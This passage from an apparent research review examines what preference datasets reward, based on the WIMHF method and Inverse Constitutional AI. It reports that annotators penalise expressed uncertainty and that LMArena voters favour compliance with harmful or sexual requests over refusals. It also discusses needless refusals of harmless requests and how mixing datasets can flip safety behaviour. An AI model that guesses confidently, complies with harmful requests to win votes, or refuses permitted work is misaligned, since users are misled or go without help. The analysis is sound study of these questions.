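In 44 of the inconsistent cases, the prompt, response and chatbot were identical. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of these as non-attitudes. In one, an annotator scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. They classified another 14 as constructed preferences. In one of these, an annotator scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then at 54, perhaps finding it balanced the first time and evasive the second. These proportions cover only inconsistent ratings, so they don't show how common non-attitudes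 are in PRISM as a whole.

WIMHF's PRISM labels are probably more reliable than individual ratings, because they compare an annotator's highest-ranked response with the lowest. Chen and colleagues report a median gap of 52 points between the highest and lowest scores in a conversation. A change of 15 points would seldom reverse the order of such a pair, but it could when all the responses are similar, as with replies to a greeting.

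Purely random labels would also do less harm to the comparison with the reward model than one might expect. If each label in the test data has a probability $\varepsilon$ of being reversed at random, and both outcomes are equally common, then

$$\text{AUC}_{\text{observed}} = 0.5 + (1 - 2\varepsilon)(\text{AUC}_{\text{true}} - 0.5).$$

If 10% of labels were reversed, a set of features with a true AUC of 0.70 would score 0.66, and a reward model with a true AUC of 0.80 would score 0.74. Both gains over chance (0.5) shrink by the same factor, so the features' gain is still two thirds of the reward model's. Such noise helps explain why all the scores are low, but not why the features do so much worse than the reward model on HH-RLHF.

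Errors that lean in one direction are a bigger problem, and Ghafouri and colleagues found signs of them in PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings for prompts. The less consistent half of the annotators rated prompts about 13 points less harmful on average than the rest. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. If preference data had the same pattern, WIMHF might report a dislike of refusals that came partly from unstable judgements. A reward model would learn the same pattern, so achieving a high share of its AUC would not rule out this problem.

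Developers could check for this by showing annotators a few pairs twice, then comparing each feature's effect on consistent and inconsistent labels. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend such repeated items as an affordable first step. They leave open whether removing or down-weighting inconsistent labels would produce better reward models.

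## What seven datasets turned out to reward

Labels record choices only among the responses that annotators saw, so Movva and colleagues begin their findings with the measurable preferences.

### What annotators could choose between

According to Movva and colleagues, annotators in PRISM and Community Alignment received the same instruction, to start a "values-guided" conversation with a chatbot. But the SAEs found quite different features in the two sets of responses.

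PRISM's features mostly concern tone and whether a response engages with the question. Of the 23 descriptions, five mention opinions and three concern whether the response identifies itself as an AI or an assistant. Three others name a subject (abortion, religion or Israel–Palestine) but describe how substantively or neutrally the response discusses it. Community Alignment's features mainly concern content, such as whether a response brings up technology, social justice, the arts, luxury or food.

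Movva and colleagues think this difference comes from how each team generated its responses. PRISM's 21 language models answered independently and at a high temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) note in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* that the models varied in their safeguards, so one might refuse a question that another answered. They also told every model to keep its answers to 50 words or fewer, which left little room for differences in length or layout. Community Alignment used a single model prompted for diverse values, and its answers varied more in content than in style.

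Two features of the data complicate the comparison. Kirk and colleagues asked each participant for six conversations, but only two were values-guided, while two were about something controversial and two could be about anything. Participants also compared different models only in the opening turn. In later turns, about 70% of the total, they compared two answers from the model they had rated highest, and these were more alike in style and content.

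In the opening turn of each Community Alignment conversation, Zhang and colleagues showed three answers prompted for diverse values and one default answer from Llama, so half of the possible pairs include the default. If the default answer tends to be a practical list and the prompted ones tend to be reflective prose, several features may partly separate default answers from prompted ones. The dataset's largest effects are consistent with this, since annotators favoured lists, practical suggestions and answers that left out sustainability. They may have liked each of these qualities, or they may have just liked Llama's default answer. A regression that controlled for which answer was the default could help distinguish these explanations, but Movva and colleagues don't report one.

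### Checking the responses before paying for labels

The SAE and its descriptions need no labels, so a developer can check the responses before collecting any. This could prevent an expensive mistake, since Zhang and colleagues paid their annotators between $28 and $90 an hour. If the list of features lacks a kind of variation the developer wants to study, they can change the models or the prompt and generate new responses. Where annotators write their own prompts during the session, as in PRISM, the developer would need a small pilot or prompts from an earlier project for this check.

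An experiment by Zhang and colleagues shows how much depends on the responses. They took PRISM's prompts and prepared three sets of responses: independent samples from one Llama model, PRISM's own responses from 21 models, and responses from Llama prompted for diverse values. A GPT-4o-based judge then labelled the pairs as if the annotator always preferred a particular value, such as tradition. The researchers finetuned Llama models on each set and used the same judge to compare the finetuned models with the original ones.

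The models trained on independently sampled answers won only about half of these comparisons, even when the answers came from 21 models. Models trained on answers prompted for diverse values won around 70% to 90%. The labels followed the same rule in every case, so the difference must come from the responses.

WIMHF's feature lists fit this result. Community Alignment has a feature for traditional, cautious choices that respect authority, active in 20% of pairs, while PRISM's list has nothing similar. Zhang and colleagues separately tested everyday prompts and found that prompting for diverse values raised the share of sets of answers with at least one traditional answer from 15% to 60%. Raising the temperature did not reliably help, because more random wording does not necessarily produce different values.

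### What annotators chose

The table lists 16 of the features that Movva and colleagues found. For each one, it shows the change in win rate at equal length and the share of pairs in which the feature is active.

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate (points) | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Uses Markdown-style formatting | +19 | 45% |
| LMArena | Avoids sexual or intimate content | −14 | 9% |
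| LMArena | Is cautious and noncommittal | −21 | 22% |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| Community Alignment | Gives direct, practical suggestions | +36 | 24% |
| Community Alignment | Uses prose instead of lists | −48 | 16% |
| HH-RLHF | Gives advice instead of asking clarifying questions | +7 | 24% |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 | 23% |
| HH-RLHF | Engages with violent or illegal requests | −14 | 9% |
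| PRISM | Gives an informative answer of several sentences | +44 | 23% |
| PRISM | Asserts definitive opinions | −8 | 22% |
| PRISM | Declines to give opinions on controversial topics | −14 | 20% |
| Reddit | Gives concise, direct advice | +31 | 19% |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 | 10% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Fulfils a harmful request | −34 | 27% |
| Tulu 3 mixture | Fulfils requests that violate content guidelines | +10 | 15% |

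Movva and colleagues report that annotators across datasets favour direct, relevant answers and structured formatting. Both patterns were already well known from earlier studies that had tested for them, and Movva and colleagues treat the agreement as a check on their method.

The full lists support the preference for direct answers, with effects of more than 30 points on four datasets. The preference for formatting is less consistent. On LMArena, Markdown gains 19 points, but having no lists or multiple options also gains 6. On PRISM, answers without lists gain 5 points, perhaps because lists are of little use in a 50-word answer.

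Most of the other preferences are specific to one dataset, and researchers probably would not have tested for many of them. Besides penalizing sustainability, Community Alignment annotators tended to reject answers that focused on luxury (−10) or recommended places off the beaten path (−7). These findings are new, but they may apply only to the kinds of answers that Llama wrote for this dataset.

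PRISM's preferences mostly concern how a chatbot should handle contentious subjects. Annotators penalised definitive opinions, but penalised declining to give an opinion even more. They also favoured a neutral, formal tone (+9) and neutral discussion of religion (+9). Movva and colleagues conclude that annotators want the right amount of balance and prefer answers with multiple viewpoints.

The evidence that PRISM annotators wanted multiple viewpoints is weak, because the feature for leaving out both sides' arguments has zero effect. The evidence on neutrality is mixed. One feature for avoiding first-person opinions in a neutral tone gains 5 points, while another for avoiding personal opinions in a neutral, informational tone loses 8. It seems safer to conclude that the annotators wanted substantive answers, since the feature for an informative answer of several sentences has by far the largest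 effect.

### The penalty for uncertainty on HH-RLHF

On HH-RLHF, responses that express uncertainty or deflect have a 14-point lower win rate than specific, direct answers. Annotators may often have been right to reject them, because a chatbot that says it doesn't know a common recipe is no help. But the labels don't record whether the uncertainty was justified. Movva and colleagues warn that a model may learn to avoid expressing uncertainty even when it doesn't know the answer.

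A rough calculation shows how this could encourage guessing. A change of −14 points means that the uncertain response wins 43% of the time, which corresponds to a difference of about 0.28 in a reward model's score. Suppose the reward model applies this as a fixed penalty, and that a noticeable error lowers the score by 2, enough to lose 88% of comparisons. A chatbot that doesn't know the answer then scores higher on average by guessing unless its guesses contain a noticeable error more than

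$$\frac{0.28}{2} = 14\%$$

of the time. Errors that the reward model doesn't recognise carry no cost at all.

Earlier research had found that training on HH-RLHF makes models more overconfident. The workshop poster, *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, had suggested that a dislike of uncertainty and follow-up questions could cause undesirable behaviour. WIMHF offers a likely explanation for the overconfidence. To confirm it, someone would have to change the labels on these pairs, train a model on them and test whether it was less overconfident.

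The evidence that annotators dislike clarifying questions is weaker, although Movva and colleagues describe the dislike as consistent. Giving advice instead of asking for clarification gains 7 points on HH-RLHF, but asking for clarification instead of giving information gains 3, and asking the user "why" gains 4. These effects are small and may not all be significant. Annotators may have disliked vague requests to "tell me more" but accepted questions that helped the conversation along.

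### Unsafe preferences on LMArena

LMArena annotators penalize refusing the user's request, and this is the largest effect in the dataset. Three of the next four effects are penalties for cautious framing, avoiding sexual content and generic one-sentence refusals. The other is for Markdown, which is unrelated to caution. Movva and colleagues consider three of the five effects potentially unsafe. In the pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, annotators overwhelmingly chose a response that complied with a toxic request over one that correctly refused it.

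Those pairs are the extreme cases, and the estimate of −31 points also covers many milder ones. Movva and colleagues used a language model to look for explicit refusals and found them in 8.8% of pairs, but the refusal feature is active in 16%. If both figures describe the same set of pairs, at least 45% of the pairs with an active refusal feature contain no explicit refusal. Some of those pairs may instead contain a partial answer or a disclaimer, and disliking these is not necessarily unsafe.

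A dislike of refusals doesn't fully account for the penalty for avoiding sexual content, although a response that refuses a sexual request also avoids the content. The penalty persisted when Movva and colleagues added the refusal feature to the regression as a control and, in a separate test, when they removed every pair in which either response explicitly refused.

Another feature on the LMArena list, producing explicit content instead of refusing, is hard to reconcile with this. It is active in 8% of pairs but changes the win rate by only 1 point. If users reward sexual content and dislike refusals, it should have a large positive effect. Movva and colleagues don't discuss the discrepancy. The description may fit the feature poorly, or the explicit responses in these pairs may have been worse in other respects.

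LMArena users write their own prompts, so a user who asks for a sexual story may well vote for the model that writes one. That vote can be sincere, but a developer may still decide not to train on it.

Before WIMHF, earlier work had shown that training on LMArena data makes models less safe, and another automated method had flagged many LMArena labels as conflicting with safety. WIMHF also links the problem to specific pairs, which a developer can then inspect or relabel.

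### The same description in different datasets

Each dataset has its own SAE, so Movva and colleagues compared datasets using 12 descriptions general enough to apply to all kinds of responses. GPT-5 mini read 10,000 random pairs from each of five datasets and marked which response, if either, fitted each description better. Movva and colleagues then used these marks in place of activations to estimate the change in win rate at equal length. They left out a description for any dataset where the feature occurred in less than 5% of pairs.

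This test uses the description itself, so its result doesn't depend on whether the description matches what the feature responds to. It does depend on how well the judge applies the description. Random errors by the judge shrink the estimated effects, just as random label errors shrink an AUC's gain over chance. If the judge is wrong on 10% of marked pairs, a true effect of +20 points would appear as about +16. Random errors can't reverse an effect's direction unless the judge is wrong more than half the time.

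Several preferences reverse between datasets. Flippant jokes raise a response's chance of winning on Reddit and LMArena and lower it on HH-RLHF. LMArena users strongly favour an informal tone, while on PRISM the penalty for informality is the largest effect of any description tested. A critical stance that emphasises harms and negative consequences helps on Reddit and hurts on Community Alignment. Reddit and LMArena tend to fall on one side of these reversals, and HH-RLHF, PRISM and Community Alignment on the other.

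These comparisons are among the paper's most useful new findings because they put different datasets on the same scale, but they don't show that the groups of people disagree. Someone might enjoy a joke about a film but not one about abortion, though both count as flippant. Kirk and colleagues steered two thirds of PRISM's conversations towards personal values or controversy, where jokes are more likely to seem out of place. On Reddit, voters are often bystanders who want to be entertained, whereas the person who asked the question may want help. To separate differences between people from differences between prompts, researchers would need to show the same pairs to both groups.

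The 12 descriptions also leave out plain refusals and compliance with harmful requests. The evidence that datasets conflict on these behaviours is substantial, although it comes from comparing separate SAEs, whose features may differ in meaning. Complying with a harmful request loses 34 points on PKU-SafeRLHF, while refusing a request loses 31 on LMArena. Part of the conflict probably reflects the datasets' purposes, since PKU-SafeRLHF exists to collect judgements about safety, while LMArena users vote for the answer they prefer.

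### Training on a mixture

Developers often combine preference datasets, and Movva and colleagues warn that conflicting preferences may cancel out or affect the model in unexpected ways. Suppose a reward model gives a feature the same weight in every context. If responses with the feature win with probability $w_1$ in one dataset and $w_2$ in another, and a share $m$ of the relevant pairs comes from the first, the model learns a weight of roughly

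$$\beta = \ln\frac{w}{1-w}, \qquad w = m\,w_1 + (1-m)\,w_2.$$

If we assume for simplicity that the LMArena effect applies to harmful requests, the complying response wins 65.5% of the time on LMArena and 33% on PKU-SafeRLHF. In a training mixture with equal numbers of relevant pairs from each, it wins about 49% of the time, so the reward model learns almost no preference either way. With three relevant LMArena pairs for every PKU-SafeRLHF pair, it wins 57% of the time, and the reward model learns to favour compliance. A developer who adjusted the mixture for an unrelated reason, such as improving the chatbot's writing, could change how the chatbot handles dangerous requests without noticing.

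A real reward model takes the prompt as input and may learn to treat the two kinds of conversation differently. It would then keep both preferences, and the chatbot's behaviour would depend on which dataset a user's message most resembled. The chatbot might refuse a harmful request worded like those in PKU-SafeRLHF but comply with the same request worded like those in LMArena. Movva and colleagues did not train models on mixtures of the datasets, so they don't show which outcome is more likely.

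Mixing datasets does not cancel out a preference they share. Responses lose 10 points on PRISM for expressing uncertainty instead of answering, and 21 on LMArena for cautious, noncommittal framing. A developer who added these datasets to HH-RLHF to make a chatbot less overconfident would probably reinforce the penalty for uncertainty.

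## Relabelling data and fitting individual annotators

Movva and colleagues use their features in two ways, both of which test whether the features matter. On LMArena, they reverse the labels of pairs in which a response refused a request. This would make little difference if the refusal feature had no bearing on what a model learns. On Community Alignment, they estimate how individual annotators differ from the average.

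### Reversing the votes against refusals

The first experiment uses the refusal feature, which had the largest effect on LMArena. Movva and colleagues rank the pairs by how strongly this feature is active and swap the chosen and rejected responses in up to 1,000 of the top pairs. They then finetune a Llama reward model with three billion parameters on the altered data and compare it with one trained on the original labels.

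The test is *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for reward models. Each of its 450 safety prompts comes with one response that refuses and three that comply. The reward model is correct if it scores the refusal highest, so random guessing would be correct 25% of the time.

The model trained on the original labels was correct only 8.9% of the time, which means that it had learned to mark refusals down. Accuracy rose as more labels were swapped and reached 46.2% after 1,000 swaps, a gain of 37 percentage points. If a refusal beats any single complying response with odds $o$, then under the Bradley-Terry formula it comes first among the four with probability

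$$\frac{o}{o+3}.$$

By this calculation, a refusal beat a given complying response about 23% of the time before the swaps and 72% afterwards.

With 450 prompts, sampling error is less than five points either way, which is too small to explain the gain. Accuracy on the rest of the benchmark, which has 1,415 prompts, stayed within the original model's 95% confidence interval. If accuracy was near 50%, that interval would extend about 2.6 points in each direction. A small loss in general performance could therefore have gone unnoticed.

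The result is stronger evidence than the regressions, which show only that a feature is associated with annotators' choices. Here, relabelling pairs selected by the feature changed what the model learned. But 46.2% is still a poor score. Another reward model built on the three-billion-parameter Llama, listed by Malik and colleagues, scores 93.1% on the same prompts.

Movva and colleagues also did not use their reward model to train a chatbot. Malik and colleagues found that a reward model's high benchmark score does not guarantee good results from such training, particularly when the reward model and the chatbot come from different model families.

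Swapping the labels could work against its purpose, because it reverses a label regardless of which response the annotator chose. Annotators almost always chose the complying response in these pairs, but if they had chosen the refusal in 50 of the 1,000, the swap would make those 50 labels favour unsafe content. Setting every label to favour the refusal would avoid this. Movva and colleagues don't say whether they made an exception for such pairs.

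### Who decides that a vote was wrong

The SAE can find the pairs in which annotators voted against a refusal, but it doesn't show whether those votes were wrong. Movva and colleagues made that judgement themselves when they called the labels "misaligned".

The paper shows four of the pairs with the strongest activations. Three involve sexual or fetishistic stories, including one about a woman and her dog. In the fourth, a user asks for an interview with the sole survivor of a plane crash, with hints that she ate the other passengers. One response is a dark comedy, and the other is a refusal on the grounds of implied harm. Many developers would want a refusal in the first three cases, but the fourth resembles plenty of published fiction, and a voter who preferred the comedy did not make an obvious mistake.

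*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) says that refusals embed moral judgements that AI systems have learned or their makers have programmed into them. Swapping the labels therefore replaces the voters' judgement with the developer's.

Votes may be a poor guide to when a chatbot should refuse. In a user study, *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), participants rated how ethically appropriate a chatbot's responses were. How the chatbot responded accounted for about 22% of the variation in these ratings, while the user's intent accounted for 0.04%. If LMArena voters judge in the same way, their votes are weak evidence of whether a particular request should have been refused.

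People may also reject a refusal when the alternative is worse for them. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants were more satisfied with hallucinated answers than with refusals. Those refusals appear to concern questions that the system couldn't answer, not harmful requests. Adding an explanation to infrequent refusals raised satisfaction from 1.23 to 1.91, so people may vote against some refusals because of how they are worded.

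This justifies not treating the votes as final, though it doesn't make the developer's judgement correct. A more cautious developer could delete the disputed pairs, which would remove the evidence against refusals without inventing evidence for them. Movva and colleagues don't report training a reward model on data with those pairs deleted. The comparison would be useful because a model with no preference for or against refusals should score about 25% on the safety prompts, and any gain beyond that has to come from labels that no annotator gave.

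### Needless refusals

Swapping labels could also teach a model to refuse harmless requests. The safety score can't detect this, because the refusal is the correct response to every safety prompt, so a reward model that always preferred refusals would score 100%. The rest of the benchmark is also unlikely to detect it, since it mostly tests whether a reward model can spot errors, ignored instructions and off-topic answers.

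Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, uses chat logs to estimate the harm done by needless refusals. Because language models respond with some randomness, the same model sometimes refuses a request and sometimes answers a nearly identical one. He compares how often users send another message in the two cases. Thirteen combinations of model and dataset had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven of them, a refusal lowered the chance of another message by 3 to 17 percentage points, and in the other six there was no clear effect.

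Movva and colleagues could have checked for needless refusals by giving the retrained reward model harmless requests that sound dangerous, each with a helpful answer and a refusal. If the model scored the refusal higher more often than it did before retraining, much of the 37-point gain in the safety score would reflect a general bias toward refusals.

### Whether the SAE was needed

Once a developer knows that voters penalise refusals, an ordinary classifier can find the pairs. Movva and colleagues used an LLM judge to flag explicit refusals for a different check, but they don't compare it with the SAE as a way of choosing which labels to swap. The experiment therefore can't show that the SAE chooses better pairs than a classifier would.

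A classifier would also be cheap. Kireyev labelled refusals with an LLM judge for about $0.30 per 1,000 conversations, so checking both responses in 100,000 pairs would cost about $60. He also used a moderation score to pick out risky prompts, and a developer could do the same to avoid relabelling refusals of harmless requests.

The SAE provides a ranking by strength, which a yes-or-no classifier lacks, and the strongest activations may mark the clearest cases. Its main advantage, though, is that nobody has to suspect refusals beforehand. That advantage is smaller here because Pasch had already set out to examine refusals, using about 50,000 votes from the same website. That study, which Kireyev cites, found that refusing on ethical grounds cut a response's win rate from 36% to 8%. Relabelling would demonstrate discovery better with a preference that nobody had thought to test.

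### Adjusted rankings of chatbots

LMArena's votes also determine a public ranking of chatbots by Elo score, a system borrowed from chess. A chatbot rated $\Delta$ points above another should win a share

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-\Delta/400}}$$

of their comparisons. Movva and colleagues recomputed the scores after swapping the same 1,000 labels. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick fell by five ranks, and 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points. Newer models that ranked highly tended to lose the most, which suggests that they refuse less often.

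A gain of 112 points is large. A chatbot that used to win half its comparisons against an opponent would now win 66% of them, so about 16 of every 100 comparisons would have to change from a loss to a win. Even a 50-point shift would require about 7 in 100 to change.

These figures put a rough limit on how much data the rankings used. Swapping 1,000 labels changes 2,000 results, one for each chatbot in a pair. If 16 chatbots each had 7% of their results changed, they can have had only about 1,800 comparisons each on average, so the exact shifts may be quite uncertain.

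The direction of the shifts follows from the procedure, since relabelling refusals' losses as wins must help chatbots that refuse often. But the results still show an incentive for companies that want a high rank on LMArena to make their chatbots refuse less, even where their own policies call for a refusal.

### Preferences that differ between annotators

For some features there may be no single preference to correct or preserve, because annotators disagree. Community Alignment records which annotator made each choice, so Movva and colleagues could give every annotator $a$ a separate coefficient for feature $j$:

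$$\Pr(y=1) = \sigma\big(\alpha + \beta_{j,a}\, z_j + \gamma\, \ell_\Delta\big), \qquad \beta_{j,a} \sim \mathcal{N}(\beta_j, \tau_j^2).$$

This is the earlier regression with only a random slope added, so each annotator has their own coefficient for the feature, drawn from a normal distribution with mean $\beta_j$ and standard deviation $\tau_j$. If $\tau_j$ is zero, all annotators respond to the feature in the same way. Movva and colleagues call a feature subjective when $\tau_j$ is large. One of their table captions calls $\tau_j$ a variance, but the reported results are consistent with a standard deviation.

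They estimate the spread in two stages, first fitting a separate regression for each annotator and then working out how much of the variation between the results is real. Even annotators with identical tastes would get different estimates, because each made a limited number of choices. If the estimates have a standard deviation of 0.50 and a typical standard error of 0.27, the real spread is about $\sqrt{0.50^2 - 0.27^2} \approx 0.42$.

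The table shows the five most subjective features and, for contrast, one of the least subjective. The last column is an estimate of how many annotators lean against the average, calculated from the rounded figures using the normal distribution.

| Feature of the response | Average coefficient | Spread | Lean the other way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses prose instead of a list | −0.37 | 0.42 | 19% |
| Uses prose without an outline or letter template | −0.25 | 0.22 | 13% |
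| Gives practical suggestions without an ethical or systemic critique | 0.39 | 0.22 | 4% |
| Emphasizes sustainability | −0.28 | 0.22 | 10% |
| Offers cultural or spiritual reflections instead of practical details | −0.26 | 0.21 | 11% |
| Does not discuss food | 0.02 | 0.07 | 39% |

Annotators differ most on prose versus lists, where the spread is almost twice the next largest. Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of annotators prefer prose, close to the 19% in the table. A model trained on everyone's choices would learn to use lists and would serve this minority badly. The food feature splits annotators more evenly, but hardly anyone has a strong view, so ignoring the disagreement does little harm.

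The ranking of the features seems fairly reliable. When Movva and colleagues split the annotators into two halves and estimated the spreads separately for each half, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.77. The 18% figure is less certain because it depends on assuming a normal distribution. If annotators fell into two camps, the true share could be quite different.

### Differences between demographic groups

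Some of this disagreement is related to annotators' demographics. Movva and colleagues found 17 significant differences in features' coefficients by age, country, education, gender or politics. Preference for prose or lists varies with age, education and gender. Political orientation is most clearly related to how annotators respond to cultural or spiritual reflections ($p = 1.4 \times 10^{-13}$), and country is most clearly related to whether they want drafted text to follow a template ($p = 1.9 \times 10^{-10}$).

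The correction for multiple tests covers the 31 features but not the five ways of grouping annotators. Correcting for all 155 tests would leave 11 of the 17 differences significant, including the link between sustainability and annotators' politics but not the one between sustainability and their country. Without knowing which groups prefer what, a developer could not use these results to choose a format for, say, older users, and an individual's own choices would be a better guide anyway.

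### Learning one person's preference

To personalise predictions, Movva and colleagues first fit a global model to annotators who had made relatively few choices. For each of the more prolific annotators, they then use between 1 and 16 conversations to estimate how far that person departs from the global coefficient. The global value acts as a prior, a starting assumption that gives way as evidence accumulates. If a person's choices alone suggest a coefficient $\hat\beta_a$ with standard error $s$, the personal coefficient is roughly

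$$\beta_a \approx \beta + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + s^2}\,\big(\hat\beta_a - \beta\big).$$

An annotator's choices might suggest a coefficient of 0.60 for prose, when the average is −0.37. With 16 randomly chosen pairs, the standard error of that estimate would be about 0.5. The fraction is then 0.41, so the personal coefficient moves 41% of the way from the average to the annotator's own estimate and ends up at 0.03, or almost no preference.

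Random pairs are inefficient because the prose feature is active in only 16% of them, so only two or three of 16 pairs would provide any information about it. If the feature were active in all 16, the standard error would fall to about 0.2 and the personal coefficient would rise to 0.42. This fits Movva and colleagues' finding that the first few conversations improved predictions more when they selected those in which the feature was strongest than when they used random ones.

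Personalising the prose feature alone raised the AUC on each annotator's remaining conversations by up to 1.1% when 16 conversations were used for fitting. The gain is statistically significant but small, about a tenth of the gap between the SAE features and the reward model on this dataset. A large gain was unlikely because most pairs don't differ on this feature and most annotators share the average preference for lists. The people who prefer prose probably benefit much more than average.

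The experiment measures only how well the model predicts choices between existing responses. It did not test whether annotators preferred new responses written using their personal coefficients. A developer could also just ask users whether they want lists, since that preference is easy to name.

### Choosing which features to personalise

Movva and colleagues personalise formatting and leave every other coefficient at its global value. They worry that unrestricted personalisation could trap people in echo chambers or give them something other than what they say they want. They acknowledge that adapting a whole reward model to each person might predict choices better, but a developer couldn't easily see what the model had adapted to.

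The spread alone does not show which features are safe to personalise. Sustainability and following a letter template have the same spread to two decimal places, but only following the template is plainly a matter of style. The developer has to decide which features are safe to personalise, much as with the votes against refusals. The SAE provides a short list of readable features to choose from.

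Restricting personalisation to a style feature may not keep values out entirely. Prose and reflective content may occur together in Community Alignment, so raising a person's prose coefficient could also favour reflective answers. A developer could test whether annotators with high prose coefficients also favour particular kinds of content. Wojtowicz and colleagues take another approach to control, letting people edit a preference model's inferences in ordinary language.

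All these results come from Community Alignment, the only dataset in which Movva and colleagues found enough choices per annotator. Even there, the data were too sparse to estimate many personal coefficients at once, so it is unclear whether personalising several features would improve much on personalising one.

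## Asking a language model for the reasons instead

In WIMHF, a language model only names differences that the SAE has already found. Inverse Constitutional AI (ICAI) leaves out the SAE and asks a language model directly why annotators chose as they did. The name refers to Constitutional AI, a training method in which a model judges responses against a written list of principles, called a constitution. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, reverse this by starting from the judgements and looking for the principles. They search for

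$$\arg\max_{c}\ \text{agreement}\big(p_o,\ p_M(c)\big) \quad \text{subject to } |c| \le n,$$

where $p_o$ is the list of annotators' choices, $p_M(c)$ is the list of choices that language model $M$ makes when it follows constitution $c$, and $n$ is the largest number of principles allowed. Agreement is the share of pairs on which the two lists match.

### From labelled pairs to a short list

ICAI begins by showing a language model two responses and telling it which one the annotator preferred. The model proposes several principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". For the tuxedo pair, it might propose selecting the response that names a specific outfit, or the one that doesn't lecture the user. By default, ICAI uses two different prompts for each pair to get a wider range of proposals.

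Many of the proposals are near-duplicates, so ICAI embeds them, groups similar ones into clusters and keeps one principle at random from each cluster. A language model then applies every remaining principle to each pair and selects the first response, the second response or "not relevant". ICAI compares these selections with the annotators' choices.

In the last step, ICAI drops principles that don't help reproduce the choices or that are relevant to fewer than 10% of pairs. It ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect votes, and the top few become the constitution.

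The testing is essential because a language model that knows the outcome can nearly always find a plausible reason for it. If the thrift-shop response had won, the model might have praised its attention to cost. Findeis and colleagues found that removing the testing and filtering reduced performance on every dataset they tried, and by more than removing any other step.

ICAI needs very little data. From 30 artificial pairs that followed three rules, such as preferring cats to dogs, it often recovered principles close to those rules. An SAE could not learn useful features from so few pairs.

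It is harder to tell whether a constitution explains real preferences, because the language model may already have the same preferences. On AlpacaEval, a set of 648 human-labelled pairs, a model with a constitution did about as well as one asked only to pick the better response. Findeis and colleagues therefore reversed all the labels. With 324 pairs for training, the model with a constitution matched 61% of the reversed labels on new pairs, while the model without one matched 34%. A constitution can therefore override the model's own preferences, but on ordinary data, high agreement is weak evidence that the principles explain the labels.

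### How ICAI differs from WIMHF

ICAI uses the labels in its first step, so it can describe expressed preferences but not measurable ones. A developer can't use it to check a set of responses before paying for labels.

ICAI also makes some use of the user's prompt. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) includes the templates for its version of the method. The template for proposing principles has no separate field for the user's prompt, but the one for the final judgement does. The final judge can therefore treat a refusal differently depending on the request, which WIMHF's regression cannot do.

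Another advantage of ICAI is that it tests each principle as worded, so there is no underlying feature that a principle could misdescribe.

The two methods also rank their findings differently, which affects how well each can find rare preferences. If a principle is relevant to a share $q$ of pairs and correct on a share $a$ of those, its score in ICAI is proportional to

$$q\,(2a - 1).$$

The term in brackets corresponds to WIMHF's change in win rate. WIMHF ranks features by their coefficient per standard deviation, which is roughly proportional to the change in win rate times $\sqrt{q}$. If a preference occurred a quarter as often, its effect would therefore have to be four times as large to keep its rank in ICAI, but only twice as large in WIMHF.

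For example, Findeis and colleagues used LMArena data to test the principle of selecting the "overly lengthy" response. It was relevant to 97% of pairs and correct on 57% of those, which gives about 14 more correct votes than incorrect ones per 100 pairs. By the same calculation, WIMHF's figures for refusals on LMArena give a difference of only 5. The 10% cut-off could exclude refusals, since only 8.8% of LMArena pairs contain an explicit one.

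ICAI's scores don't control for length either. On PRISM, when the principle about numbered lists was relevant, the response with a numbered list won 72% of the time, which corresponds to a 43-point increase in win rate. But WIMHF found that, at equal length, PRISM answers without lists gain 5 points. Much of this difference is probably because answers with lists tend to be longer, and PRISM annotators strongly favoured fuller answers.

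### The head-to-head comparison

Movva and colleagues compared the two methods on five datasets, using each method's top ten features for each dataset. They first ran a separate regression for each method, with all ten of its features and a control for length. They then put both methods' features into one regression, where a feature had to add predictive information beyond the other features from both methods to be significant. The table shows how many of each method's ten features were significant.

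| Dataset | WIMHF, separate | ICAI, separate | WIMHF, joint | ICAI, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 7 | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| Community Alignment | 9 | 5 | 7 | 1 |
| HH-RLHF | 9 | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 8 | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| Reddit | 10 | 4 | 9 | 3 |
| Total of 50 | 43 | 28 | 34 | 21 |

WIMHF leads on four datasets. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the methods tie when tested separately, but ICAI leads 8 to 4 in the joint regression. This may be because many of that dataset's labels depend on whether a response is harmful, a broad question that suits ICAI's general principles. GPT-4 also helped produce the labels, so principles proposed by a language model may fit them unusually well.

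The comparison comes from the WIMHF paper, which used ICAI's original code and settings, except that it asked for ten principles instead of the default five. The paper reports that the pattern also holds with five. Several choices could still have favoured WIMHF.

The most important difference is how Movva and colleagues measured the features. A language model marked which response fitted each ICAI principle better. They describe no such marking for WIMHF's features, so they presumably used the SAE's activations. The language model's marks are coarser than activations and include its mistakes.

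At a fidelity of 0.5, replacing the activations with marks could halve a feature's correlation with annotators' choices. Reaching the same significance would then take about four times as many pairs, so some of the 43 features might not pass. A fairer test would have the same judge apply both lists of descriptions to the same pairs.

The ranking could also help WIMHF, because Movva and colleagues used regressions that control for length both to choose its ten features and to test them. ICAI's selection did not control for length, so a principle that mainly reflected length could reach its top ten and then fail the test.

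Movva and colleagues acknowledge that counting significant features also doesn't show how much each one matters, so they compared the content of the lists as well. None of ICAI's principles captured LMArena users' preference for unsafe responses or for Markdown, and ICAI tended to miss specific findings such as the penalties for sustainability and luxury on Community Alignment. Its significant principles were more general, such as answering the question directly with specifics.

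ICAI can find the preference for formatting that it missed here. In their own study of biases, Findeis and colleagues generated 400 candidate principles and found one that favors numbered lists. On data from LMArena, this principle was relevant to 46% of pairs and correct on 62% of those, close to WIMHF's figures for Markdown.

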